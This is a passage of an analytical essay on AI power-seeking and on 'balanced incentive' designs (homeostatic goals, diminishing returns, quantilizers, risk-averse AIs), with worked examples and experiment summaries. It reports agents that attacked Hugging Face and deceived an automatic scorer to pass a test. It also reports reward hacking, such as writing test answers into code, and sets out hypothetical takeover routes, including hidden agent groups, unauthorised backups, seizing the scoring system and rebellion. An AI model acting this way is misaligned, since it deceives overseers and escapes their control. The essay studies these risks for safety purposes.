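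Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that the incident feels more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. After another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, she suggests, agents might try hard to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside an AI company, draw newer models into it, and end up controlling the company's research. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to set up such a group within six months.

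A commenter suggested a simpler explanation: the agents were trying very hard to finish a task, and hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that. This fits July's events well, but it isn't very reassuring, because Cotra's scenario doesn't require agents to love power either. The weak point of her scenario is the assumption that motives will keep changing in the same direction as abilities. The agents mostly tried to deceive an automatic scorer and only rarely seemed to think about deceiving people. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible, and if that works, the next models could be much more capable without being more ambitious.

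### Why the evidence changes few minds

People who disagreed about power-seeking before these events mostly still disagree. A calculation with invented numbers helps explain why. Suppose an agent that would seek power over people if it could win behaves well in a given test with probability 0.9, because it usually has nothing to gain by behaving badly. For an agent that would not seek power, the probability is 0.99. The chances of a harmful act are therefore 0.1 and 0.01. Bayes' rule gives these results for two researchers who start with very different estimates of how likely the agent is to be the power-seeking kind.

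| Initial estimate that the agent would seek power | After good conduct | After a harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78% | 98% |
| 10% | 9% | 53% |

Good behaviour in a test barely changes either estimate, and more tests help only if they are independent. Ten independent good results would lower the higher estimate to about 61 per cent. But if the agent behaves well in every test because it recognises that it is being tested, the tenth result adds almost nothing to the first.

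A harmful act should have a much larger effect, and with these numbers it raises the sceptic's estimate from 10 to 53 per cent. In practice sceptics rarely move so far, because they dispute the 0.01 chance that an agent with no interest in power over people would do something harmful. Such an agent might quite often do so if the instructions were unclear, or if the task was impossible and other agents were already cheating. If the chance is 0.08, the sceptic's estimate rises only from 10 to 12 per cent. The disagreement over unclear instructions in the shutdown tests is in effect about this number.

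The strength of the evidence also depends on how researchers search for failures and report them. If they try 100 independent scenarios and announce only that at least one produced a harmful act, the sceptic's estimate that the agent seeks power rises only to about 15 per cent. A power-seeking agent is almost certain to fail at least once, but an agent that does not seek power will also do so about 63 per cent of the time. Full counts are far more informative. With these numbers, ten harmful acts in 100 scenarios would be overwhelming evidence of power-seeking, while one would be evidence against it.

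Nobody searched for the attack on Hugging Face, so it does not have that weakness. Its strength as evidence depends on how likely agents were to attack the company if they only wanted to pass a test. OpenAI's findings about training suggest that this was fairly likely, in which case the attack would change a sceptic's view only slightly. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

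## How balanced incentives are meant to limit power-seeking

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began training its models to stop when a task is impossible. A more general proposal is to give an agent several goals that it can fully satisfy, or that matter less to it as it makes progress on them, so that extra resources soon add little. Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher, takes this idea from biology and economics in *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024). Animals keep their temperature and water near a healthy level, and people generally prefer a fair amount of everything they want to a great deal of one thing. The proposal has no established name. "Balanced incentive design" is a descriptive label, and Pihlakas writes of homeostasis, diminishing returns and balancing.

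The proposal would change an agent's goals rather than its capabilities. Pihlakas argues that bounded goals lower the stakes of optimisation and thus the incentive for extreme actions. He presents them as one of several things a safe agent needs.

### Two kinds of goal

A homeostatic goal is to keep some quantity *x* near a target:

value = −(*x* − target)²

If the target is 10, the value is 0 at 10 units, −4 at 8 or 12, and −100 at 0 or 20. An excess is as bad as a shortfall of the same size, so the agent has a reason to avoid excess rather than be indifferent to it. Similarly, a gardener who keeps adding water to a houseplant will eventually kill it.

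The other kind of goal is open-ended but has diminishing returns. A common choice is the natural logarithm:

value = ln(1 + *x*)

Each additional unit adds value, but the gains soon become small. The first 10 units add 2.40, the next 10 add 0.65, and going from 990 to 1,000 adds only 0.01.

Pihlakas thinks the homeostatic form suits final goals like those of living things, and the open-ended form suits instrumental goals such as making money. One reason is that people can save money for next year but can't drink next year's water today.

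An agent can have goals of both kinds and add up their values. Suppose it has exactly the water it needs and no gold. Gaining a thousand units of gold would add 6.9, but being three units short of water would subtract 9, so the agent would refuse to give up three units of water for the gold. Pihlakas wants safety goals to work in this way. An agent could have a target of zero disturbance to its surroundings. It could accept a slight disturbance in exchange for a benefit elsewhere, but as the disturbance grew, the penalty would rise much faster than any gain from gold.

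### Why an agent turns to its most neglected goal

Suppose an agent has 9 units of food and 1 of water, and can get one more unit of either. The table shows what each would add under three value functions.

| Value function | One more food | One more water |
|---|---|---|
| food + water | 1 | 1 |
| ln(1 + food) + ln(1 + water) | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| −(food − 10)² − (water − 10)² | 1 | 17 |

The linear agent gains the same from either, so if food is even slightly easier to find, it will collect food forever and never drink. The other two agents choose water because their functions are concave, meaning each further unit adds less than the one before. They therefore gain most from whichever goal they have neglected most. The logarithmic agent keeps collecting both in roughly equal amounts, while the homeostatic agent stops when it has 10 of each.

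The logarithmic agent still gets both food and water when it weights them unequally. If it gives food nine times the weight of water, and both are equally easy to get, it ends up with about nine times as much food as water. A linear agent with the same weights would have no water.

Linear sums are also used to train language models. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) points out that a 2022 method from Anthropic combined scores for helpfulness and harmlessness in a weighted sum. As an invented example with equal weights, suppose one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, while another scores 4.5 for each. The linear sum favours the first answer by 10 to 9. If we apply ln(1 + *x*) to each score before adding, the second answer wins by 3.4 to 3.0, because the first answer's high helpfulness score no longer makes up for its low harmlessness score.

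Pihlakas also expects balancing to help with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The boat that went in circles to hit green blocks is an example. If hitting *x* blocks had been worth ln(1 + *x*), the 101st would have added only 0.01, and finishing the race would soon have been the better choice. Balancing helps less when a flaw lets the agent fake the target itself. The agent with a bucket over its head could see no dry tomato plants, so it would have met a homeostatic goal of zero visible dry plants.

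### A gamble for 1,000 units

The shape of the value function also affects which risks an agent will take. Suppose an agent can keep 10 units of some resource for certain, or gamble on getting 1,000 and have nothing if it fails. The units might be computing capacity, and the gamble might be an attempt to take control of a data centre. The gamble pays when

chance of success × value of 1,000 units + chance of failure × value of 0 units > value of 10 units

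With the logarithm, 10 units are worth ln 11, or 2.40, and 1,000 units are worth ln 1,001, or 6.91. Having nothing is worth 0, so the chance of success must be greater than 2.40/6.91, or about 35 per cent. The table gives the result for this and four other value functions.

| Value of *x* units | Value of 10 | Value of 1,000 | The gamble pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| ln(1 + *x*) | 2.40 | 6.91 | About 35% |
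| 1 − e^(−*x*) | 0.99995 | Almost exactly 1 | About 99.995% |
| *x*, but never more than 10 | 10 | 10 | Never |
| −(*x* − 10)² | 0 | −980,100 | Never |

In Carlsmith's inequality for when an agent has reason to seek power, these functions bring the value of success closer to the value of the agent's best acceptable alternative. Success is worth 100 times as much as what the agent already has to the linear agent, less than three times as much to the logarithmic agent, and no more to the capped agent.

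A bigger prize does little to tempt the logarithmic agent. If the prize is a million units instead of 1,000, the agent still needs a chance of success above 17 per cent to take the gamble. Lowering that threshold to 1 per cent would take a prize of about 10¹⁰⁴ units. But the agent will take the original gamble if it thinks it has an even chance. Diminishing returns therefore deter it from gambles that are unlikely to succeed, but only a limit on value removes the attraction of a certain gain.

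The capped agent's result also depends on it already having 10 units. If it had only 4, success would raise its value from 4 to 10, and it would gamble whenever its chance of success was above 40 per cent. With the same 4 units, the linear agent would gamble above 0.4 per cent and the logarithmic agent above about 23 per cent. An agent with bounded goals has no reason to gamble when it has enough, but it may take large risks when it is short of something.

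In the last row, the agent has to hold all 1,000 units if it wins. If it could throw away the 990 it did not need, winning would be worth 0, the same as keeping what it had, so the risk of failure would still deter it.

### Satisficers and quantilizers

Two older proposals also try to avoid extreme behaviour, but they change how an agent chooses instead of what it values. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. If it requires an average of at least 10 units, it will accept either the certain 10 or the gamble at a 1 per cent chance of success, which also gives 10 units on average. The rule does not determine which it picks. A homeostatic agent with a target of 10 ranks the gamble below the certain 10.

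The other proposal is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor developed at MIRI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market. A maximiser would ignore the risk of accidentally crashing the market. A quantilizer starts from ordinary plans, such as those human traders might propose, and ranks them by expected profit. It then picks one at random from the best fraction *q*, for example the top tenth. If *q* is 1, it imitates the traders, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser over the plans they might propose.

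This procedure limits how much harm the agent can be expected to do. It never picks a plan outside the best fraction, and it makes each plan inside that fraction at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any kind of harm, then,

expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from an ordinary plan

Suppose one in 100,000 of the traders' plans would crash the market. A quantilizer with *q* set to 1 per cent would cause a crash at most once in 1,000 choices. A maximiser would cause one every time if crashing the market were the most profitable plan. The quantilizer's limit holds even if nobody can tell which plans are dangerous, because it depends only on *q* and how often ordinary people propose such plans. Likewise, if one ordinary plan in a million involved seizing power, this quantilizer would choose such a plan at most once in 10,000 choices.

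Choosing at random from the top fraction *q* of plans limits the agent's ability. A random choice from the top 1 per cent is roughly as good as the best of a hundred ordinary plans, which may not be enough for the scientific breakthroughs that people want from advanced AI. Lowering *q* produces better plans but weakens the guarantee in proportion.

The guarantee also weakens if the agent applies the rule separately to each small step. With *q* at one half, each step can become twice as likely as it would be in ordinary behaviour. After 20 steps, a particular sequence can be about a million times as likely, even though no single step looks unusual. Designers can avoid this by applying the rule once to the whole plan, but they then need a collection of complete plans that are ordinary and mostly safe.

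### Learning to balance safety and reward

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas tested concave value functions on simple simulated agents in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2023). A maximin rule improves whichever goal is doing worst and ignores the rest. A soft maximin rule gives that goal extra weight but still takes account of the others. Their preferred function, SFELLA, treats gains and losses differently:

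value = ln(1 + *x*) if *x* is above 0, and 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise

A gain of 3 is worth about 1.4 and a loss of 3 about −19, so the agent puts far more weight on avoiding a bad result on any one goal than on improving a good one.

In one test, an agent had to carry bottles along a corridor of five squares. It earned a reward for each delivery but sometimes dropped a bottle, which broke and brought a penalty. Smith and colleagues compared SFELLA with an existing method that considers the reward only after safety reaches a set threshold. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes and repeated this 100 times.

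Both methods ended at the same level, but SFELLA made fewer mistakes while learning. In some runs the threshold agent stopped improving at deliveries around episode 2,000 and caught up only around episode 4,000. While it was still exploring, every route to finishing the job seemed too dangerous, so it often did nothing useful. SFELLA always gave deliveries some weight and did not get stuck.

Other results were less favourable. SFELLA did badly in a puzzle where the agent had to move a box without pushing it into a corner. When the experimenters made the safety signal stronger or weaker, SFELLA beat the threshold method in 5 of 16 cases and lost in 2, a less clear advantage than they had expected.

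In another test, closer to the gamble, an agent moved between a source of food and a source of drink, and collecting either one used up some of the other. A linear agent settled on a single resource, while agents with concave functions collected both. Smith and colleagues then added gold, which did not run down, and raised its value in steps to 16 times the starting level. They compared SFELLA with an older function called MORE, which has an upper limit and so hardly responds to gains.

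When gold was at its highest value, SFELLA spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps on it and MORE spent 40. MORE visited the gold most often when it was worth two to four times its starting value, and less often as its value rose further. SFELLA's visits kept increasing, though more slowly, which left it slightly short of food and drink.

We would expect this pattern from the gamble. An agent with diminishing returns works harder for a larger prize, but an agent with a real limit on value soon has enough. However, the agents could not seize anything from anyone, so the experiment shows how the functions affect the way an agent divides its time, not how they affect its interest in power.

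### The gridworld benchmarks

A good value function is useful only if an agent can learn to act on it. Pihlakas built eight small environments to test whether agents can, and published revised results in November 2025. The agent moves around a five-by-five grid. Depending on the test, it must keep its food and drink within healthy ranges, collect gold and silver without neglecting either, leave enough food to grow back, or take turns with another agent.

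He trained agents with three standard reinforcement learning algorithms for about a million steps each, repeated this 100 times, and tested the agents on layouts they had not seen. He also ran OpenAI's GPT-4o mini once on each test. For comparison, he tested an agent that moved at random and one that followed simple handwritten rules. The table gives average scores; higher is better.

| Test | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
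|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, the more the better | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food within a range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and drink within ranges | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, with gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Two agents sharing one food source | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The best trained agents were nearly perfect when more food was always better, but did no better than chance when they had to stop at the right amount. The handwritten rules did well, so the task was possible. Using the same layout in training and testing raised the best score for keeping food within a range only to −72.91. Pihlakas also saw cases in which an algorithm did well on average, succeeding in 95 per cent of trials, but failed badly in the rest.

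These results are evidence that specifying a balanced reward is not enough to produce a balanced agent. A score close to that of random movement suggests that most of the agents had not learned the task, and larger networks and longer training might do better. The results do not show that the agents became maximisers, because the total scores don't reveal whether an agent ate too much or starved.

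The agent's structure may matter too. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) studied an agent with several internal needs, each with its own target. If the agent stayed where one resource was plentiful, it met one need but fell short on the others. As the title indicates, agents made of separate modules had an advantage, so part of the difficulty may come from using a single network for every need.

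A balanced agent isn't necessarily helpful. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), an agent can fetch food and either eat it or pass it to a partner who cannot reach any. The agent's energy falls by 0.003 at each step and rises by 0.1 with each meal, so one meal lasts about 33 steps. An agent that regulates only its own energy has no reason to hoard food once it is full, but it gains nothing directly by passing the food on.

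The proposed remedy is to link the two agents' internal states, so that the partner's hunger affects the agent as its own hunger would. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) extends the work to a case where both agents can move but occasionally have accidents. An injured agent can't move again until its partner feeds it. In this work, concern for others is added to homeostasis and does not follow from it alone.

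### Runaway behaviour in language models

Language models already have a concept of "enough", so we might expect them to do better. Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested this with four text-only tasks, using Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both long superseded. Each model did each task 10 times, with 100 steps per run. At every step, it received the current amounts and the reward for its last action, then chose how much to consume or harvest.

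Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target. With two targets, they often began well and then let one quantity rise far beyond its target. When they had to divide a fixed harvest between two goods with diminishing returns, they often put everything into one of them. A hint to balance the two helped a lot but did not prevent every failure. The table describes four of the failed runs.

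| Model and task | What it did | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | From step 31, raised its consumption of one good by 5 at most steps, from 15 to 325 | 10,978 above one target, 3 above the other |
| GPT-4o mini, two targets | Kept a reasonable balance for 41 steps, then kept adding to one good | 227 above one target, 5 above the other |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, two goods, no hint | Put its whole harvest into one good from step 11 | 1,076 of one good, 154 of the other |
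| GPT-4o mini, two goods, with the hint | Put its whole harvest into one good from step 6 | 1,105 of one good, 125 of the other |

In the third run, the model never switched back to the neglected good. If each good were worth ln(1 + *x*), then by the end one more unit of the neglected good would have been worth about seven times as much as one more unit of the other.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that language models look balanced but have an underlying bias towards maximising a single goal. They suggest several possible causes. Training may have added rewards together linearly, or the models may fall back on maximising when confused. Long, repetitive tasks may push their internal states towards erratic behaviour, much as people become bored or tired. The models may also increasingly copy their own recent actions instead of following the original instructions.

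The first run in the table fits the last explanation best. An agent that wanted as much as possible would have asked for a huge amount straight away. GPT-4o mini asked for 15, then 20, then 25, which looks more like continuing a series of numbers than like greed. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also gives copying as its main hypothesis, but adds that nobody yet knows why the failure appears only with more than one goal. If copying is the cause, the experiment is weak evidence about whether language models want things without limit. It does show that a model can understand a limit and still not keep to it, which is a problem for balanced incentives whatever the cause.

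It is also hard to say how common the failures were, because the paper gives examples of failed runs but no overall rate. Some runs were successful to the end. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, an online account of the work by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, explains that averages would be misleading. Failures began at different steps, and some runs favoured one good while others favoured the other, so an average would make the models look balanced. That is a good reason to read individual runs, but the researchers could still have counted the failures. Most of the research took place during a hackathon of about a week in early 2025.

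Pihlakas and colleagues cite related problems found by other teams. In Vending-Bench, a test in which models run a simulated vending machine over a long period, every model had some runs that went off course, and the models rarely recovered. As in *BioBlue*, running out of working memory did not seem to be the cause. In another study, language models playing slot machines went bankrupt much more often when they could choose their own targets and bet sizes. An agent that valued money with diminishing returns would have become more careful as its losses mounted, since each remaining pound would have been worth more to it.

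None of these experiments tested a language model trained to balance its goals. The models in *BioBlue* only read about the rewards during the experiment. One suggestion is to train a model on five quite different tasks at once, with diminishing rewards for each, and make it divide its time among them. It might then learn to move on when a task is going well enough, rather than perfect one task and ignore the others.

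## Whether balanced incentives remove the motive for power

Suppose training made an agent value several quantities as its designers intended. If it needed 10 units of something, it would have no use for 1,000, but it could still want to make sure nobody took the 10 away.

### Security

An agent with a homeostatic goal will pay to prevent deviations from its target. With a squared loss, a 1 per cent chance of a deviation of 10 costs 0.01 × 10², or 1, in expectation. The agent would therefore accept a certain deviation of almost 1 unit in some other quantity to remove the risk. If the loss were simply equal to the size of the deviation, the same risk would cost only 0.1. In general,

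expected loss = (average of *x* − target)² + variance of *x*

Once the average is on target, all the remaining loss comes from variance. The concavity that discourages gambles therefore also gives the agent a reason to make its surroundings more predictable, and one way to do that is to control the people who might interfere.

Trying to take control could protect an agent's resources, but it also risks losing them. Suppose the agent has the 10 units it needs, but each day there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody takes them permanently. If it tries to take control and succeeds, the units are safe forever. If it fails, it loses them at once. The table shows when the attempt is worthwhile for an agent that cares only about what it has on one future day.

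| Day the agent cares about | Chance of losing the units by then if it does nothing | The attempt pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 1% | 99% |
| In 10 days | About 10% | About 90% |
| In 100 days | About 63% | About 37% |
| In a year | About 97% | About 3% |

A linear agent that could only keep or lose its 10 units would have the same thresholds. The shape of the value function gives no protection here, because the agent is trying to keep what it has rather than get more. Quieter measures, such as a hidden reserve or an unauthorised backup, carry less risk and could be worthwhile even for an agent that looks only a few days ahead. They would still be power-seeking if the developers had not intended them.

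It is unclear how strongly real systems are drawn to certainty. Jemal Young wrote *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals* (2026) and said in the discussion that the idea of an AI becoming a maximiser to reduce uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far". The attack on Hugging Face later provided some evidence for a milder version of this idea, because many agents that already had the right answer joined in to make sure of passing. But they believed they would probably fail if they didn't, so they were not spending effort to remove a risk as small as 1 per cent.

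One answer to the insurance problem is to give the agent a short horizon. Pihlakas points out that somebody who orders 100 paperclips does not usually want them to stay in the bin forever, and may be about to collect them. An agent that understood the order would have nothing to guard after delivery. A short horizon suits short tasks better than running a company, where the agent has to care about next year.

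Designers could also cap the loss. With a cap of 25, a 1 per cent chance of a deviation of 10 carries an expected loss of 0.25 instead of 1. But an agent that is already 5 units off target then has nothing more to lose, and will take any gamble that might bring it back. A gentler method is to make the loss grow by 10 for each unit beyond 5. A deviation of 100 then produces a loss of 975 instead of 10,000. The agent still dislikes gambles, but will give up much less to prevent a disaster.

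Pihlakas also expects balanced agents to accept new targets more easily, because less is at stake in each change. This is plausible for small changes. Judged by its old target of 10, an agent loses only 1 by moving to 11, but it loses 100 by moving to 20, as much as it would by dropping to 0. Designers could instead define the target as whatever the operators currently want. The agent would then have no reason to defend the old number, but it might try to persuade the operators to choose an easy target.

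A more direct answer is to make power one of the balanced quantities. Suppose an agent has a target of 10 units of computing capacity, and could remove the risk in the first example by taking 5 more. The penalty for the excess would be 25 and removing the risk is worth only 1, so the agent would not take the extra capacity. This works only for kinds of power that developers can measure. A count of processors would not include influence over an official, for example.

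### Paying an agent not to rebel

People can also reduce an agent's need for insurance by guaranteeing that it gets what it wants. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes doing this for wants that take few resources to satisfy, but recommends first trying to prevent unintended motives.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) argues for training AIs to value additional resources less the more they have, so that they would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The aim is for even a misaligned AI to prefer a modest, reliable payment to a risky rebellion. *Risk-Averse AIs* points out that a risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over would instead want more than half the universe to give up the attempt.

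The table gives the smallest payment that would be worth as much to the AI as attempting a rebellion. In this invented example, a successful rebellion gives the AI 1,000,000 units and a failed one leaves it with nothing.

| Chance of success | Payment if *x* units are worth *x* | If worth ln(1 + *x*) | If worth 1 − e^(−*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 999 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 900,000 | About 251,000 | 2.3 |
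| 99% | 990,000 | About 871,000 | 4.6 |

With the logarithm, the payment is small when the AI has even odds of winning, but it soon becomes unaffordable as its odds improve. With the last function, which has an upper limit, the payment stays small even when the AI is 99 per cent sure of winning. Forethought accepts that the general condition for a deal fails when an AI is so powerful that its rebellion would almost certainly succeed.

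Even a value function with a limit may not stay limited in practice, because the value of resources depends on what an agent needs them for. An AI that fears a future war may value each additional unit of resources more than the last, up to the amount it needs to win, and this brings back the security problem.

Critics object that payments would only postpone a takeover until the AI was sure to succeed, and people would lose the warning that a failed attempt gives. Defenders reply that an AI could give that warning by showing evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment. People might not learn much from a failed takeover anyway. They could dismiss it as one company's mistake, and people outside the company might never hear of it, as a defender of the proposal argued in the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*.

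The delay would be useful if paid AIs helped make later ones safe. But an AI that works only for payment has no reason to do good work where its employers can't check it, and safety research is often hard to check. This objection seems stronger than the one about warnings, because it reduces what people could gain from the delay.

### Satisficers and ties

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers satisficers too, even though they seem to avoid the insurance problem. A satisficer has no reason to remove a 1 per cent risk if a 99 per cent chance of success is good enough. But in the example with shutdown and three other outcomes, a satisficer that chooses at random among the acceptable outcomes still avoids shutdown in three cases out of four, by the same symmetry as before.

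A rule for breaking ties changes this. The example here uses an invented probability and is not from Turner and Tadepalli. Suppose each outcome has an independent 0.9 chance of being acceptable. If the agent shuts down whenever shutdown is acceptable, it does so in about 90 per cent of cases. If it shuts down only when shutdown is acceptable and the three other outcomes are not, it does so in 0.9 × 0.1³, or about 0.09 per cent, of cases. The agent's standards are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the tie-breaking rule.

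This does not contradict the theorem, because a rule that favours shutdown by name makes the agent harder to retarget.

An agent that shut down at every opportunity would be useless, so developers would want a rule more like "do the task, and shut down when told to". They would still have to train the agent to follow it. Satisficing helps because an agent that finds both finishing the task and shutting down acceptable gives up nothing it wants by obeying, while a maximiser might give up a lot.

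We can't predict what a satisficer will do unless it has a rule for breaking ties. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, imagined one that only has to press a button to make a single paperclip. It would meet its standard whether it pressed the button and stopped or turned the universe into cream cheese and then pressed the button.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies a related design, in which agents aim, in the simplest case, for a target expected value of some quantity. The target gives such an agent no reason to reduce variance, so it has no motive for insurance. But like a satisficer, it needs some other reason to prefer a guaranteed 10 to a gamble that averages 10.

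### A tireless helper

Even an agent with a good tie-breaking rule might build another agent without one. Armstrong gave an early version of this argument in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). A maximiser does at least as well on average as a satisficer with the same utility function. If a satisficer would otherwise need a complicated plan to meet its standard but can easily rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be the simplest way to meet it.

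In one reader's example, a game show contestant accepts anything with an expected value of at least 9 paperclips. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 paperclips or goes on to the next round, where the host offers her 9 and then, if she refuses, 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, so before the toss her expected winnings are 8.5, which is below her standard. A maximiser would wait for the 10, which raises the expected winnings to 9. She should therefore turn herself into a maximiser before the toss.

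Another reader replied that she could choose a whole plan in advance, including refusing the 9. In this example, that means acting as a maximiser would. But the example works only because the best plan is the only one that meets her standard. If her standard were 8.5, she could stay as she was.

An agent that dislikes excess also has a reason not to create a paperclip maximiser. If it values having 9 or 10 paperclips and gets nothing from having more, a helper that made as many as possible would ruin its result. But it might still build a helper to guard the right number tirelessly. A critic raised this point with Pihlakas in a version of the lazy-agent argument. In the critic's example, an AI with several goals wants both lunch and an impenetrable fortress around its paperclips, and it can have lunch while the helper builds the fortress.

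Whether building a helper is worthwhile depends on what else the agent wants. Suppose the agent is 99.99 per cent sure of meeting a goal worth 100 points. A perfect helper can add at most 0.01 points to its expected score. Building one is worthwhile only if the agent values the drawbacks, including the effort, the risk of the helper going wrong and any disturbance it causes, at less than 0.01 points in total. If the penalty for a disturbance is the square of its size, a disturbance of only 0.1 units would cancel the gain.

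The agent must also be able to build a helper it trusts. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that the helper would ruin the goal, the expected loss would be 0.1, ten times the possible gain. An agent can reduce this risk by copying itself and removing only the copy's laziness, but it has to know which parts to remove.

Pihlakas replied to the critic that a main agent is responsible for its helpers and that the law would hold it to account. Legal liability deters an agent only while people can trace the helper and impose a penalty that the agent wants to avoid. His better answer is that a well-designed agent, before starting a helper, would weigh the harm the helper might do to the agent's other goals.

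An agent that is completely satisfied with its chance of success and indifferent to side effects gains nothing from creating a helper, but it may lose nothing either. It still needs an aversion to creating helpers that people have not approved. Armstrong thought only an extremely well-programmed ban would be enough. A trained aversion might cover more cases than a written definition, but its reliability would depend on the training.

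### Rewards and learned goals

The replies so far assume that an agent values what its reward function measures. Training does not guarantee this, because different motives can lead to the same rewarded actions.

Redwood Research describes a motivation as a pattern in an AI's thinking that favours actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. An agent trained with the reward −(*x* − 10)² might come to want *x* to be near 10, or it might come to want reward. The second agent would keep *x* near 10 only as long as that earned the most reward. If it could take control of the scoring system, it could give itself the maximum reward whatever the value of *x*, and might then want to stop anyone from correcting the score.

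Current systems show some signs of this kind of motive. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that they routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing the answers to particular tests into a program. The misbehaviour is still somewhat incoherent, but Redwood thinks it increasingly resembles a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. A concave reward would not by itself remove such motives.

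When the stakes in training are small, an agent's choices may not show how it values larger amounts. Suppose developers reward ln(1 + *x*) but never offer more than 100 units. One agent might learn that function for every amount. Another might learn it only up to 100 and value each further unit the same as the 101st, at about 0.01. The two would make identical choices throughout training. But if they could risk 100 units for a chance at a million, the first would need a chance of success above 33 per cent, and the second only about 0.05 per cent.

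Time limits raise a similar problem. An agent with five minutes to solve a maths problem might learn to want it solved within five minutes, or to want it solved eventually. Training would penalise an agent with the second goal if it spent the five minutes writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve the problem. But if the agent always worked on the problem during training, its concern for what happens after the five minutes could go unnoticed.

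Young thinks it is possible but very unlikely that training on limited tasks would produce a limitless inner goal. He lists more direct routes to one, such as training on open-ended tasks or rewarding a total score with no end point or time penalty. When a reader objected that training a model to "be helpful" has no natural stopping point, he answered that such models stop without trouble. That is fair for ordinary requests, but in the *BioBlue* experiments some models kept a balance for dozens of steps and then abandoned it, so good behaviour on short tasks is not enough evidence that a limit will last.

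In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a defender was unsure whether training could make superintelligent AIs reliably risk-averse in situations far from their training. The defender thought the chances somewhat better for less advanced AIs, which could then help with later ones. Developers could test part of this claim by offering models real choices over a wide range of stakes, but they could not safely include a real chance to take over the world.

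### Rivals and manipulators

An agent with exactly the intended values could still lose to agents without them. Pihlakas lists this among the risks of his own proposal, because balanced agents would not try to gain as much power as agents without limits. Suppose two agents each begin with 100 units of resources. The balanced agent stops there, while the other reinvests everything and doubles its holdings every year. After ten years the second agent has 102,400 units, 99.9 per cent of the total.

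The balanced agent could respond by gathering resources to defend itself, but this would give it the motive for power that the design was meant to remove. People could instead enforce limits on the unrestrained agent, as competition authorities do with companies, and balanced agents might help by reporting what they saw. The safety of balanced agents would then depend on institutions, and developers competing for an advantage might not accept the limits.

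Opponents could also exploit the targets. An agent with a squared loss would give up as much as 400 points to prevent a deviation of 20, so anyone who could credibly threaten such a deviation would have a lot of influence over the agent. Pihlakas describes an opponent who endangers something the agent protects so that the agent does harm defending it. Even without an opponent, an agent given an impossible target could damage its other goals while trying to reach it.

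Limiting the loss would reduce how much the agent would concede to such threats. Designers could also have the agent report unusual pressure and wait for instructions, though an opponent might then paralyse it with false alarms. Pihlakas hopes for agents that cooperate without being naive, but he has not shown how to build them.

Payments create a related weakness. An AI that prefers a modest, certain reward to a risky rebellion may also accept a modest bribe to help with a crime. Its employers could outbid the bribe, but only if they knew about it. An aversion to the crime would be better protection, but diminishing returns do not give the AI that aversion.

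### What the design offers each side

Someone who strongly expects capable AIs to seek power would see the design mainly as a way to gain time. It could make a misaligned AI less likely to rebel while rebellion is still risky, and some of these AIs might help people make later ones safer. This would only work if developers can train an AI to value additional resources less as it gains more, even though they cannot choose its goals precisely. That isn't absurd, since developers can test attitudes to risk with many small bets without knowing what an AI would do with the money. There would also have to be a period when AIs are capable enough to be useful but not almost certain to succeed if they rebel. Anyone who expects the first dangerous AI to take over easily would expect very little help from the design.

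Someone with a weak prior can see balanced incentives as a precaution against the occasional agent that acquires a limitless goal. Balanced incentives also give developers a reason to avoid reward functions that let a very high score on one goal make up for failure on another. To accept this case, the person must believe that a reward's shape can influence what an agent values, and that unusual goals are likely enough to justify the effort.

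The insurance problem deserves more concern than its place in a list of objections might suggest. An agent that writes code from habit may have no quantity it wants to protect. If developers successfully train it to treat every deviation from a target as a loss, they may give it a reason to seek control that it did not have before.
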